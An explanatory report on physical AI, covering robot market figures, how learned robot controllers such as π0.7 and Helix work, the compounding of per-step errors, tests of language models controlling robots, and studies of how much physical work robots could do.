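# Robots after chatbots: why automating physical work is argued to matter more, and what it means for safety

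## What the claim says and where robots stand in 2026

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a machine, such as a factory arm, a warehouse cart, a two-legged robot or a driverless car. Generative AI, the kind most people have used, produces text, images, sound or code. Companies don't yet agree on a name for physical AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found them using "embodied AI", "embodied machine intelligence" and "generative physical AI" for roughly the same thing.

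Many people in business, government and research now think physical AI will matter more than generative AI. Their economic claim is that much of what people pay for has to be grown, made, carried, cleaned or repaired, so a technology that can do this work would raise output more than one that writes and draws. Their safety claim is that a moving machine can injure a person directly, and that machines able to run factories or fight wars would give whoever controls them a kind of power that text on a screen does not. A machine's economic effect need not match the danger it poses. A slow, light robot might change the economics of warehouses and hurt almost nobody, while a few hundred badly designed driverless lorries could kill people without noticeably changing any country's output.

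Both claims rest on how a robot differs from a chatbot. Once a company has trained a language model, another copy of an answer costs almost nothing, but each additional robot needs motors, sensors, a battery and assembly. CSET observes that such parts improve far more slowly than software. Physical AI should therefore spread more slowly than chatbots did, however valuable it turns out to be.

Mistakes differ as well. A person can usually read a chatbot's answer and throw it away before anyone acts on it. A robot has no draft stage: its action is its output, and by the time a supervisor notices the error the box is already on the floor. Ranadive (2026), in *The U.S. is winning the AI chatbot war*, draws the contrast as one between a typo and a crashed truck. That is too neat. A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer can hurt a patient who trusts it, and a software agent that runs code or moves money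 acts without a draft too. Nor are all robots equally dangerous. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, points out that a humanoid does not weigh thousands of pounds or travel at more than a couple of miles an hour. A surprise that would be deadly for a car might cost the humanoid's owner some china. (Sexton adds a proviso, that the robot is not "misaligned", meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended.)

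### Who makes the claim

Most of the strongest advocates of the economic claim have something to sell. Nvidia, Jensen Huang's chip company, supplies processors and simulation software to robot developers, and CSET quotes its prediction that soon "everything that moves, or that monitors things that move" will be an autonomous robotic system. Amazon, which reports a million robots in its operations, expects physical AI to change everything in robotics. Analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley expect the market for humanoids, robots with a roughly human body plan, to grow from tens of millions of dollars to $5 trillion by 2050. Ranadive, who founded the venture firm Bow Capital, writes that the market for AI that can handle physical things "dwarfs" the market for AI that generates text, but he gives no figure for either.

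These people may still be right. But a chip company would make the same prediction whether the evidence for it was good or poor, so outsiders can learn little from the prediction itself.

Policy researchers have less financial stake in the answer and tend to be more careful. CSET takes the possibility of a breakthrough seriously and has mapped the whole supply chain, but it doubts that progress in AI will carry over easily to machines that must navigate the physical world. It calls the gap between demonstrations in controlled settings and millions of affordable, independent robots "enormous". Some researchers who study economic growth make stronger claims than the companies selling robots, arguing that robots able to build robots could speed up the growth of production. These researchers don't sell robots, but their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions about how fast factories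 could copy themselves.

The Chinese and US governments have begun to act as if the economic claim were true. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical applications and treats robots as a main driver of growth, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising most new foreign-made advanced robots for import or sale. DW reports that the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, gave the security of American supply chains as one reason. Rivalry between the two countries would explain both measures even if neither government had a firm view about what robots will do.

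### Kinds of robot

Arguments about robots often go wrong because the word "robot" covers machines with little in common. Most robots now in factories are arms that repeat a path an engineer has programmed. Such an arm can weld the same seam thousands of times while sensing almost nothing, because the factory brings every part to the same position. By the definition above, it barely counts as physical AI.

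The most common robotic vehicles in warehouses are flat, wheeled machines that lift a shelf and carry it across the building. They have to navigate, but people or robot arms handle the individual goods. Engineers call this handling manipulation, which covers grasping, moving, assembling or otherwise working on objects. A learned manipulator is an arm, or a pair of arms, controlled by a trained model instead of a fixed program. It can use a camera to work out how to grasp an object in a bin, even though nobody specified the object's position in advance. The economic claim depends on this machine more than on any other, because so much physical work consists of handling objects whose positions vary.

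"Humanoid" describes a robot's body, which may have legs or wheels, not how the robot is controlled. One humanoid may run on a learned model, another may play back a dance routine, and a person may steer a third from the next room. According to IFR's 2026 report on service robots, relayed in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often depend on remote human operation. Despite the enthusiasm for physical AI, Ranadive considers humanoids a distraction because a suction arm can sort parcels without rest, and legs would add nothing.

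A driverless car doesn't need to manipulate objects, but it works on public roads, where its operator cannot control who steps into the road. The other machines mostly work in what engineers call a controlled environment, a workplace where the operator can decide the layout, the objects and who has access. Sexton counts driverless cars and autonomous weapons as embodied AI along with robots, so a single market figure for the whole field may cover all three.

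### How many robots there are, and what they earn

Factories had a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to IFR's September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 9% more than a year earlier and over twice the number seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, but the total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new machines must have replaced old ones. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. The United States came second with almost 38,500, just ahead of Japan. IFR, the industry's own federation, forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. That is growth of about 7% a year after 2026, so IFR expects no sudden break in the trend this decade.

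Transport and logistics robots are the largest group of professional robots outside factories. Their sales rose 21% in 2025 to 117,500, out of almost 250,000 professional service robots sold, according to LiveNews.co.nz's report on the IFR data. Robots that guide or inform visitors were the next largest group, followed by floor-cleaning robots.

Ranadive's "dwarfs" can only be a forecast, because generative AI is far ahead on present sales. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) counts $100 billion of annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic together by July 2026, about six times as much. The figures are not quite comparable, because annualised revenue multiplies a recent month by twelve and the robot figure predates the latest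 installation count. The price of a welding arm is also a poor measure of the value of the cars it helps to make. Still, most of the $16.7 billion bought arms that replay programs, so sales of physical AI are even smaller.

Humanoids are a small but very fast-growing part of the robot market, and estimates of shipments vary widely. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted close to 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, up 432% on a year earlier and more than the roughly 18,500 shipped in all of 2025. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 for the same six months. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports, without comment, a Chinese industry committee's claim of more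 than 40,000 from China alone. The counts probably differ because they define humanoids differently. IFR, which counts only machines taller than 140 centimetres and meant for professional use, found about 7,000 sold in 2025.

In the newest figures, Counterpoint Research counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far, with most of the growth coming from parks, shops and other public places, according to the Chinese financial news report *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (东方财富网, 2026). Chinese companies are the overwhelming majority of makers on any of these counts. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's estimate that Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half and Chinese customers took about 78%. The average price fell within a year from around $37,000 to just under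 $30,000, and the industry's revenue for those six months was about $740 million. AgiBot, the largest maker, had revenue of close to $300 million in the same period, according to its co-founder in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026).

How buyers use humanoids matters more to the claim than how many they buy. IDC estimates that about 70% of first-half shipments went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres, where the robots mainly produce training data for other robots. The remaining 30% or so went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025. Counterpoint's more detailed breakdown shows a similar split, with more than 60% going to entertainment, research, education and data collection, about 19% to guiding visitors and helping shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing (杨, 2026,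 *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*).

Smart Analytics Global, on the other hand, puts "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70%. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless "commercial" includes a lot of paid entertainment, such as a robot that a shopping centre hires to dance at an opening. Counterpoint's categories are more useful for judging the economic claim because they separate production from display. By Counterpoint's numbers, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. If IFR's forecast for the year holds, factories installed roughly 330,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same six months, or about 80 for every humanoid.

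### Robots at work and robots on order

Companies do use a few humanoids. Digit, a robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (the plastic bins warehouses use to carry goods) at a GXO Logistics site in Georgia. Sellers also reports, from Agility's filing with the US securities regulator, that Digit moved about 25,000 totes at facilities of the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% "operational accuracy". If that means the share of totes it handled correctly, Digit mishandled about 500. Employers pay a fee of about $500,000 to try Digit.

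Figure 02 robots from the start-up Figure AI loaded sheet metal for eleven months at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. By the time Figure retired them, they had handled over 90,000 parts and helped build more than 30,000 cars, according to Sellers. BMW is now testing another company's humanoid in Leipzig. In China, 杨 reports, groups of AgiBot's G2 robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and the robot maker Galbot announced in March 2026 that a wheeled, two-armed machine had passed acceptance on a line at the battery maker CATL.

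These deployments show that a humanoid can do paid work for months. They show less about versatility, the supposed reason for building a humanoid. Sellers notes that each American deployment covers one task in one controlled area, and that 100,000 totes is a small volume for a large distribution centre.

Announced targets are much larger. Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California in the last quarter of 2026. Elon Musk told investors not to expect a weekly output of 20,000 for at least a year, and said Tesla would start selling the robot to other firms around the end of 2027. At 20,000 a week, Tesla would build about a million robots a year, more than the number of industrial robots that the world's factories installed in 2025. GXO has signed an agreement with the robot maker Apptronik that could bring up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into its warehouses over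 four years. The number depends on trials that begin only in 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Outside analysts expect less. The research firm Gartner predicted in January 2026 that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies would move humanoids past the experimental stage in manufacturing and supply chains, and that fewer than 20 would put them into production. It expects wheeled machines built for one purpose to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now. IFR lists the obstacles as unfinished safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry. Market activity has also slowed a little. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics, one of the best-known makers of walking robots, has shelved a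 stock listing, and that Chinese regulators are slowing a rush by humanoid companies to list their shares.

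## How a learned robot controller works and how reliable it is

Engineers train the model that controls a learned manipulator instead of programming each movement. They train a large model on recordings of many tasks, often from many different robots, then adapt it to a particular job. Researchers call the result a robot foundation model. A vision-language-action model is a robot foundation model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that every leading company working on the hardest handling tasks now starts from a pretrained model of some kind. How far robots get beyond the single-task deployments of 2026 depends largely on how well these models work with objects and in places that were missing from their training data.

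### From camera images to movements

The American start-up Physical Intelligence has published one of the fuller descriptions of such a model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). Suppose somebody tells a two-armed robot to clean a kitchen. A planning model first breaks the order into short instructions such as "open the fridge door". The robot supplies its current joint positions and its latest camera images, usually one from the front and one from each wrist, along with up to six earlier frames from each camera. A vision-language model with four billion parameters (numbers set during training) encodes these inputs and the instruction. The engineers built it from Google's Gemma 3, which had already been trained on images and text, so it could recognise a fridge before it had processed any recordings of robots.

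A second, smaller network, the "action expert", uses this encoding to produce 50 movement commands, which last one second on most of the robots in the study. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new set, which the network has meanwhile computed from newer images. The robot can therefore adjust its movements two or three times a second, for example if a cup slips. Conventional control software drives the motors to carry out each command.

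Physical Intelligence trains the model mainly by imitation. In simplified form, the engineers adjust the parameters to maximise

log π(a | o, C),

averaged over all the recordings. Here *a* is the run of movements that the recorded robot made, *o* is what its cameras and joint sensors had registered up to that moment, and *C* is the prompt. The expression π(a | o, C) is the probability that the model assigns to those movements. Maximising its logarithm makes the model likely to do what the recorded robot did in a similar situation. The formula has no term for safety, which is part of the difficulty of certifying a learned controller.

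People do the same task in different ways, which is a problem for imitation. If half the demonstrators reach around the left of a bottle and half around the right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the bottle. The action expert avoids this with a technique called flow matching. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes until they form one plausible movement, either left or right.

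Imitation also reproduces bad demonstrations. Physical Intelligence therefore labels each recording with its speed, any mistakes, and a quality score from one to five. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality five and no mistakes. The labels let the company train on clumsy and failed attempts, including runs it recorded while testing earlier models, without teaching the robot to be clumsy. Versions that Ai and colleagues trained without the labels, or without the test runs, completed fewer tasks per hour. A separate image-generating model can also give the controller a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds ahead, which is a more exact target than words.

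Other companies use similar designs. Figure's *Helix* describes a slower network that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one that sends movement commands 200 times a second. A walking robot also has to keep its balance, and in the next version, Helix 02, Figure gave this job to a third network, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and on practice in simulation. This network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

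π0.7 can do some things that its training recordings did not contain. It folded a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy industrial arms that had never been used for laundry, and did about as well as expert human operators on their first try with those arms. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person talked it through the steps. On making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, the single general model matched earlier models that the company had tuned for each task separately. These are the company's own tests of its own product, but they are evidence of transfer, meaning success with objects or in places outside the training data.

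### Where the data comes from, and why there is so little

The most direct way to get training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes operators doing this hundreds of times for a single task. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of both the operator's and the robot's time. People can also record demonstrations without a robot by using hand-held grippers with cameras. Researchers used such a device to collect over 10,000 hours of household demonstrations for *RDT2*, a general-purpose robot model.

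Simulation costs even less because a computer can run many virtual robots at once. It works best for walking and navigation. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the outcome depends on the forces between the fingers and the object. Rivière and Denain give this as one reason why navigation is ahead of handling. Video of people is the most plentiful source of training data. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a humanoid learned from human video alone to navigate in response to spoken-style instructions. But a video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard the person gripped it, and a robot's hand has different joints from a person's.

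Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in the journal *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He described a "100,000-year data gap" between language models and robots. By comparison, the 10,000 hours of data used to train *RDT2* amount to a little over one year.

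Companies are now collecting data much faster. Figure says that Index, its collection of recorded human behaviour, grows by about 35 minutes of experience every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. At that rate, it gains 2,100 years of experience per calendar year. Figure would need about 48 years to collect 100,000 years' worth at a constant rate, but less than six if the rate doubled every year. However, an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of somebody folding towels, and nobody knows how much data a robot needs. Robots may need less than language models did, because they start from models that can already recognise a towel, or more, because small differences in friction or stiffness can decide whether a grasp holds.

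Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful soon, so that they could gather the missing data as they worked. Many companies hope for something similar. Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*, an analysis for investors, argues that each hour of paid work should improve Figure's model, which should win the company more work. π0.7's gains from recordings of earlier test runs support part of this argument, because they show that robots can learn from their own attempts. But a robot that loads sheet metal 90,000 times collects a lot of data about one movement. To learn to handle variety, it has to work in varied places, and it isn't yet reliable enough for most of them. The market counts for 2026 suggest that many humanoids go to data-collection centres rather than to customers with work to do, perhaps for this reason.

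The companies' other claim, that broad pretraining reduces the data each new task needs, has better support. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which a pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) likewise reports that pretraining substantially cuts the data a customer has to supply. But the service the company opened in October 2026 still asks customers to upload recordings and tune the model for their own robots. That same month, Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) quoted the company as saying that real-world applications "are not easy".

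### Whether cameras can replace touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, raised a different objection in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argued that more of the same kind of data will not help enough because it leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people use them constantly to adjust their grip. Video does not record what these receptors sense. He says earlier successes in speech and image recognition depended on engineers having found good ways to capture sound and pictures, and that no comparable tradition exists for touch.

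Physical Intelligence soon produced some evidence against this view. In September 2025 Holson had published 15 household challenges for robots, choosing several that seemed to require a sense of force, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. The company's robots, which have no force sensors, completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. According to Holson, a wrist camera shows the rubber fingertips bending and the bread sinking under the knife, and the model infers the forces from those images.

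This refutes the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that robots need touch to do such tasks at all, but it doesn't show that cameras are enough for reliable work. Rivière and Denain report that the company's success rate across its attempts at the challenges averaged only about 52%, and that the robot with the key was around five times slower than a person. Figure has added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips and cameras to its palms, and says these allow handling that was previously out of reach, such as picking out individual pills. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (Gaba, Rana and colleagues, 2026) also lists force and touch readings among the data that robot models rely on. So Brooks may still be right about finer work, such as feeling for a key in a pocket, where a robot's cameras can't see it.

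### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain judged robots on fourteen concrete tasks, using whichever robot did each task best. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and gave each task one of five grades.

| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
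| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task commercially in a limited area | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
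| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and the economic value is proven | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |

All three of the navigation tasks among the fourteen have reached at least the pilot grade, but warehouse picking is the only one of the eleven object-handling tasks that has. A ten-centimetre error that is acceptable when a robot crosses a room would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

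The review's main example of picking is Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods ranging from books to bags of sweets. It works at close to human speed in an area without people, and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is over 99% and possibly 99.9%. These figures come from interviews, not published measurements. Over 10,000 picks, a robot would need help 100 times at 99% reliability and ten times at 99.9%.

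Robotic assembly remains mostly in the laboratory. The closest thing Rivière and Denain found to a furniture-building robot could position one type of wooden plank while a person did all the screwing. No robot had tried to connect the cables inside a whole PC. The battery maker CATL is a partial exception. It claims that humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. The task is hard because flexible cables twist and sag, but the sockets are easy to reach and the factory can keep everything else the same.

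The best laundry result has the same explanation. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. In three months of commercial work, a DYNA robot folded over 200,000 towels, and 99% passed the quality check. Physical Intelligence's robots, which attempt a wider range of clothes, succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time on harder items such as jeans.

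Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer to new tasks and settings is the main obstacle, because most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. They consider speed less important. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day, and few owners would mind if the laundry took all afternoon. Holson similarly says that a robot that worked well in a video can fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to require about ten times as much data.

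Since February, there has been more publicity about robots in factories than evidence of how well they work. According to Sacra, Figure has put 40 of its newer Figure 03 robots into the BMW plant where its earlier robots worked for eleven months, but that doesn't show how often the new ones succeed at their tasks. Reliability also depends on hardware, because a robot with a broken wrist fails however good its learned controller is. Problems with the electronics in the earlier robots' forearms and wrists led Figure to redesign those parts.

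Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, should make comparisons easier. On 1 December 2026 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that a Chinese model had taken first place on a simulated benchmark, RoboDojo-Sim, ahead of models from Nvidia and OpenAI, with an average success rate of 36.05%. This score means that the best general models are far from reliable across a varied set of tasks. It doesn't mean that robots fail at two-thirds of useful work, because benchmark designers choose tasks hard enough to separate the competitors. Rankings also deserve some suspicion. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* says that tests on real robots are expensive, and describes teams that volunteered to judge pairs of models for a shared ranking but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

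### Figure's trials in thirty homes

In September 2026 Figure ran the largest public test of transfer by any humanoid maker so far. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, without first collecting any data there. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, called the ability to work in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics and posted four hours of video.

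The robots had three jobs: to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, to make a bed, and to fold a towel and put it in a basket. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A second model with the same design, trained on the same task recordings but not pretrained on the Index data, completed 9%.

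Only the homes and objects were unfamiliar. Figure had trained both models on the same three jobs in other places. The test therefore measured whether a robot that can make a bed can also make an unfamiliar one in an unfamiliar room, as a household robot must, but not whether it can learn a new job.

The 9% comparison also somewhat overstates the advantage of Helix 2.5, because the weaker model started from random numbers. Most competitors, and Figure's own previous model, start from a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text. Figure has shown that pretraining on recordings of human behaviour works much better than no pretraining, but it has given less evidence that it works better than pretraining on pictures and text. The closest evidence is Figure's report, relayed by 爱范儿, that Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as Helix 02 and had the same success rate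 across the 30 homes as Helix 02 had in a single home where it had trained.

Even so, a 56% completion rate is high compared with the general record. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for the finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. A robot that leaves the job unfinished 44% of the time is not ready to sell, but the result is good evidence that learned controllers can work in rooms where they have not trained.

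### Why long tasks fail

A robot can be good at every step of a job and still fail at the job. If a task has *n* steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the task, its chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. For a 50-step task, that chance is about 61% if the robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and about 95% if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. A viewer of a short video would hardly notice this difference in reliability at each step.

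The formula is useful for judging demonstrations. In January 2026 Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, which took 61 separate actions according to *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026). A robot that was 99% reliable at each action would finish about 54% of the time, and one that was 95% reliable would finish about once in 23 attempts. A viewer therefore can't tell from a single successful run which of these reliability rates the robot has.

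The way errors compound across steps also helps explain the size of the jump in Figure's home trials, from 9% to 56% overall. If, for illustration, those rates applied to tidying 14 toys, the success rate per toy would have risen from about 84% to about 96%. Raising it to 99% would bring success on the whole job to 87%. When a test gives no credit for partial success, a moderate gain at each step looks like a large gain overall, and further moderate gains may too.

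So far the calculation assumes that every error is final, and many are not. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up again. If the robot notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, its effective success rate per step becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). For a task of 50 steps, the chance of finishing is then:

| Success at first try, per step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
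| 95% | 8% | 28% | 78% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and corrects nine in ten of its errors finishes a task more often than one that gets each step right 99% of the time and corrects none. This favours learned controllers, which plan again from new images several times a second. An arm that replays a fixed program will close its gripper even when the object isn't there. Engineers also have a reason to train on imperfect recordings, because a model trained only on flawless demonstrations has no examples of what to do after a mistake. Rivière and Denain report that in Figure's hour-long package-sorting demonstration, the robot sometimes struggled but recovered without long failures.

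Some errors, such as breaking a glass or overcooking a steak, can't be repaired. Rivière and Denain give this as one reason cooking is so hard for robots. In other cases, a person fixes the error. A warehouse can easily arrange this by having one worker look after many arms, but the owner of a household robot probably bought it to avoid having to help in the kitchen.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. If a robot succeeds at 99.9% of steps in half of all homes and 98.1% in the other half, it averages 99% per step. It would finish a 50-step job about 95% of the time in the first group and 38% in the second, for an average of 67%, compared with the 61% the formula predicts. Clustering therefore raises the average but leaves some customers with a robot that fails more often than it succeeds. A company can respond by selling only to customers whose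 buildings suit the robot, which is roughly what warehouse automation companies have done.

### General language models as robot controllers

The models described so far learned from recordings of robots or people in motion. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tested what general language models, which have had no such training, can do with a robot. They tested Anthropic's Claude models and some competitors.

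In August 2025 Anthropic split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude and the other could not. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude needed about half the time, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Most of the advantage came from an unglamorous job, connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team was faster at some of the programming. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself, and with only two teams on one day the result is little more than an anecdote. (The team with Claude also sent its robot towards the other team's table at a metre a second, after a mistake in arithmetic. An organiser grabbed it in time.)

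Claude couldn't do the tasks alone in 2025, but by June 2026 a newer version, Claude Opus 4.7, could do most of them. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report that Opus 4.7 took an average of nine and a half minutes to complete the four tasks that both human teams had managed, about 19 times faster than the team with the older Claude. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It steered the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but couldn't correct the ball's path with the small, quick adjustments that people learn after a few tries.

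Writing software for a robot is a different skill from controlling its movements directly, and the programs in Project Fetch relied on the manufacturer's software to keep the robot upright. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models both with and without such help. When the models issued movement commands directly to a simulated arm in a kitchen, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation for legged robots while the models computed each command. Balancing in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made fewer than one every two seconds.

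Results improved greatly when a language model supervised a vision-language-action model, accepting or changing its proposed movements. Yet on familiar tasks, every language model made the robot perform worse than it did unsupervised, mostly by overruling good movements. Supervision helped only on new tasks. The vision-language-action model could do none of three unfamiliar tasks by itself, but Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest language model in the study, completed a significant share of them when supervising it. A simple pointer that identified the object at a chosen spot in the camera image raised Mythos Preview's success rate with direct commands from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. Berman and colleagues infer that testing a language model by itself underestimates what it could do with a good controller.

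Outside the simulator, the models also had to walk a real four-legged robot once around an office corridor. All of them failed, usually because they lost track of where the robot was. One walked the robot into a rubbish bin, which the robot then dragged for a couple of metres. Another, Grok 4.1 Fast, detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

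## How much work is physical and when a robot is cheaper than a worker

Physical tasks take up 46% of the hours people work in the United States, according to Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff's study for Anthropic, *What work can robots do?* (2026). According to 최's Korean news report, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (2026), they reviewed about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations and accounted for how long each task takes and how many people have each job. They measured task exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or is related to, not a forecast of lost jobs.

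Legate-Yang and Massenkoff asked whether an existing robot could do each physical task, and in what surroundings. Robots can do some tasks only in a place designed for them, such as an assembly line. Other tasks need a reasonably orderly site, such as a warehouse. Robots can do still others even in unpredictable surroundings, such as on a road. Counting all three settings, robots can do 74% of physical work, or 34% of all working hours.

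That 34% is far more than robots' commercial record would suggest. Of the eleven object-handling tasks that Rivière and Denain examined, only warehouse picking had got beyond the laboratory. Much of the gap arises because most of the 34% depends on limited settings. For example, an arm that can tighten wheel nuts on an assembly line, where every car stops in the same place, can't help a driver with a flat tyre. The 34% also includes driving, which involves no object handling.

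Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to robots. Nursing and general repair are less exposed because robots can do little of that work, even in highly controlled places. Workers in exposed jobs are more likely to be male and tend to have less education and lower pay. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of working time goes to tasks that robots or language models can do. The rest goes to tasks that are highly interpersonal or require physical skills that robots don't yet have.

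Each year, robots have become able to do only about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. At that rate, they would need about 34 years to become able to do half of what is left. But learned controllers are too recent to have much affected this trend, which was measured over decades, so it is weak evidence of how fast those controllers will improve.

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also found that over the past 50 years wages and employment declined more in jobs exposed to robots than in other jobs. Foreign competition hit many of the same factory jobs, so this pattern doesn't show how much of the decline robots caused.

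### Ranking jobs by what robots might do

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff measured what robots can do now. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) asked which jobs robots would affect if physical AI achieved what its developers hope for. They used 78 research, industry and standards documents to list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects, moving over ground and planning a route. To describe the jobs, they used O\*NET, a US database that rates how much each occupation requires each of 52 human abilities.

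A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, on a scale from 0 to 4. It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, in the roles of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. Sartor and colleagues averaged the ratings and divided by four, which gave a number X between 0 and 1 for each pair. For each ability *a*, they added up the numbers for all 16 capabilities *c*:

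R(a) = Σ X(c, a), summed over the capabilities.

The exposure of an occupation *o* is then a weighted average of these sums:

E(o) = Σ R(a) · w(o, a) / Σ w(o, a), summed over the abilities.

The weight w(o, a) is the ability's importance in the occupation multiplied by the level the occupation requires. Spatial orientation, knowing where you are in relation to other things, has the highest R, at 11.75 out of a possible 16. Written expression has the lowest, at 0.31, so a job that depends on finding one's way around a site scores higher than one that depends on writing. Finally, Sartor and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the average occupation gets zero and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

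Of 774 occupations, pile-driver operators ranked first on the index, lorry drivers seventh, airline pilots fourteenth and university teachers of foreign languages last. Pilots rank high because flying demands a lot of spatial orientation and precise control, which robots in general are good at or might become good at. The index doesn't measure whether an airline could fly passengers without a pilot.

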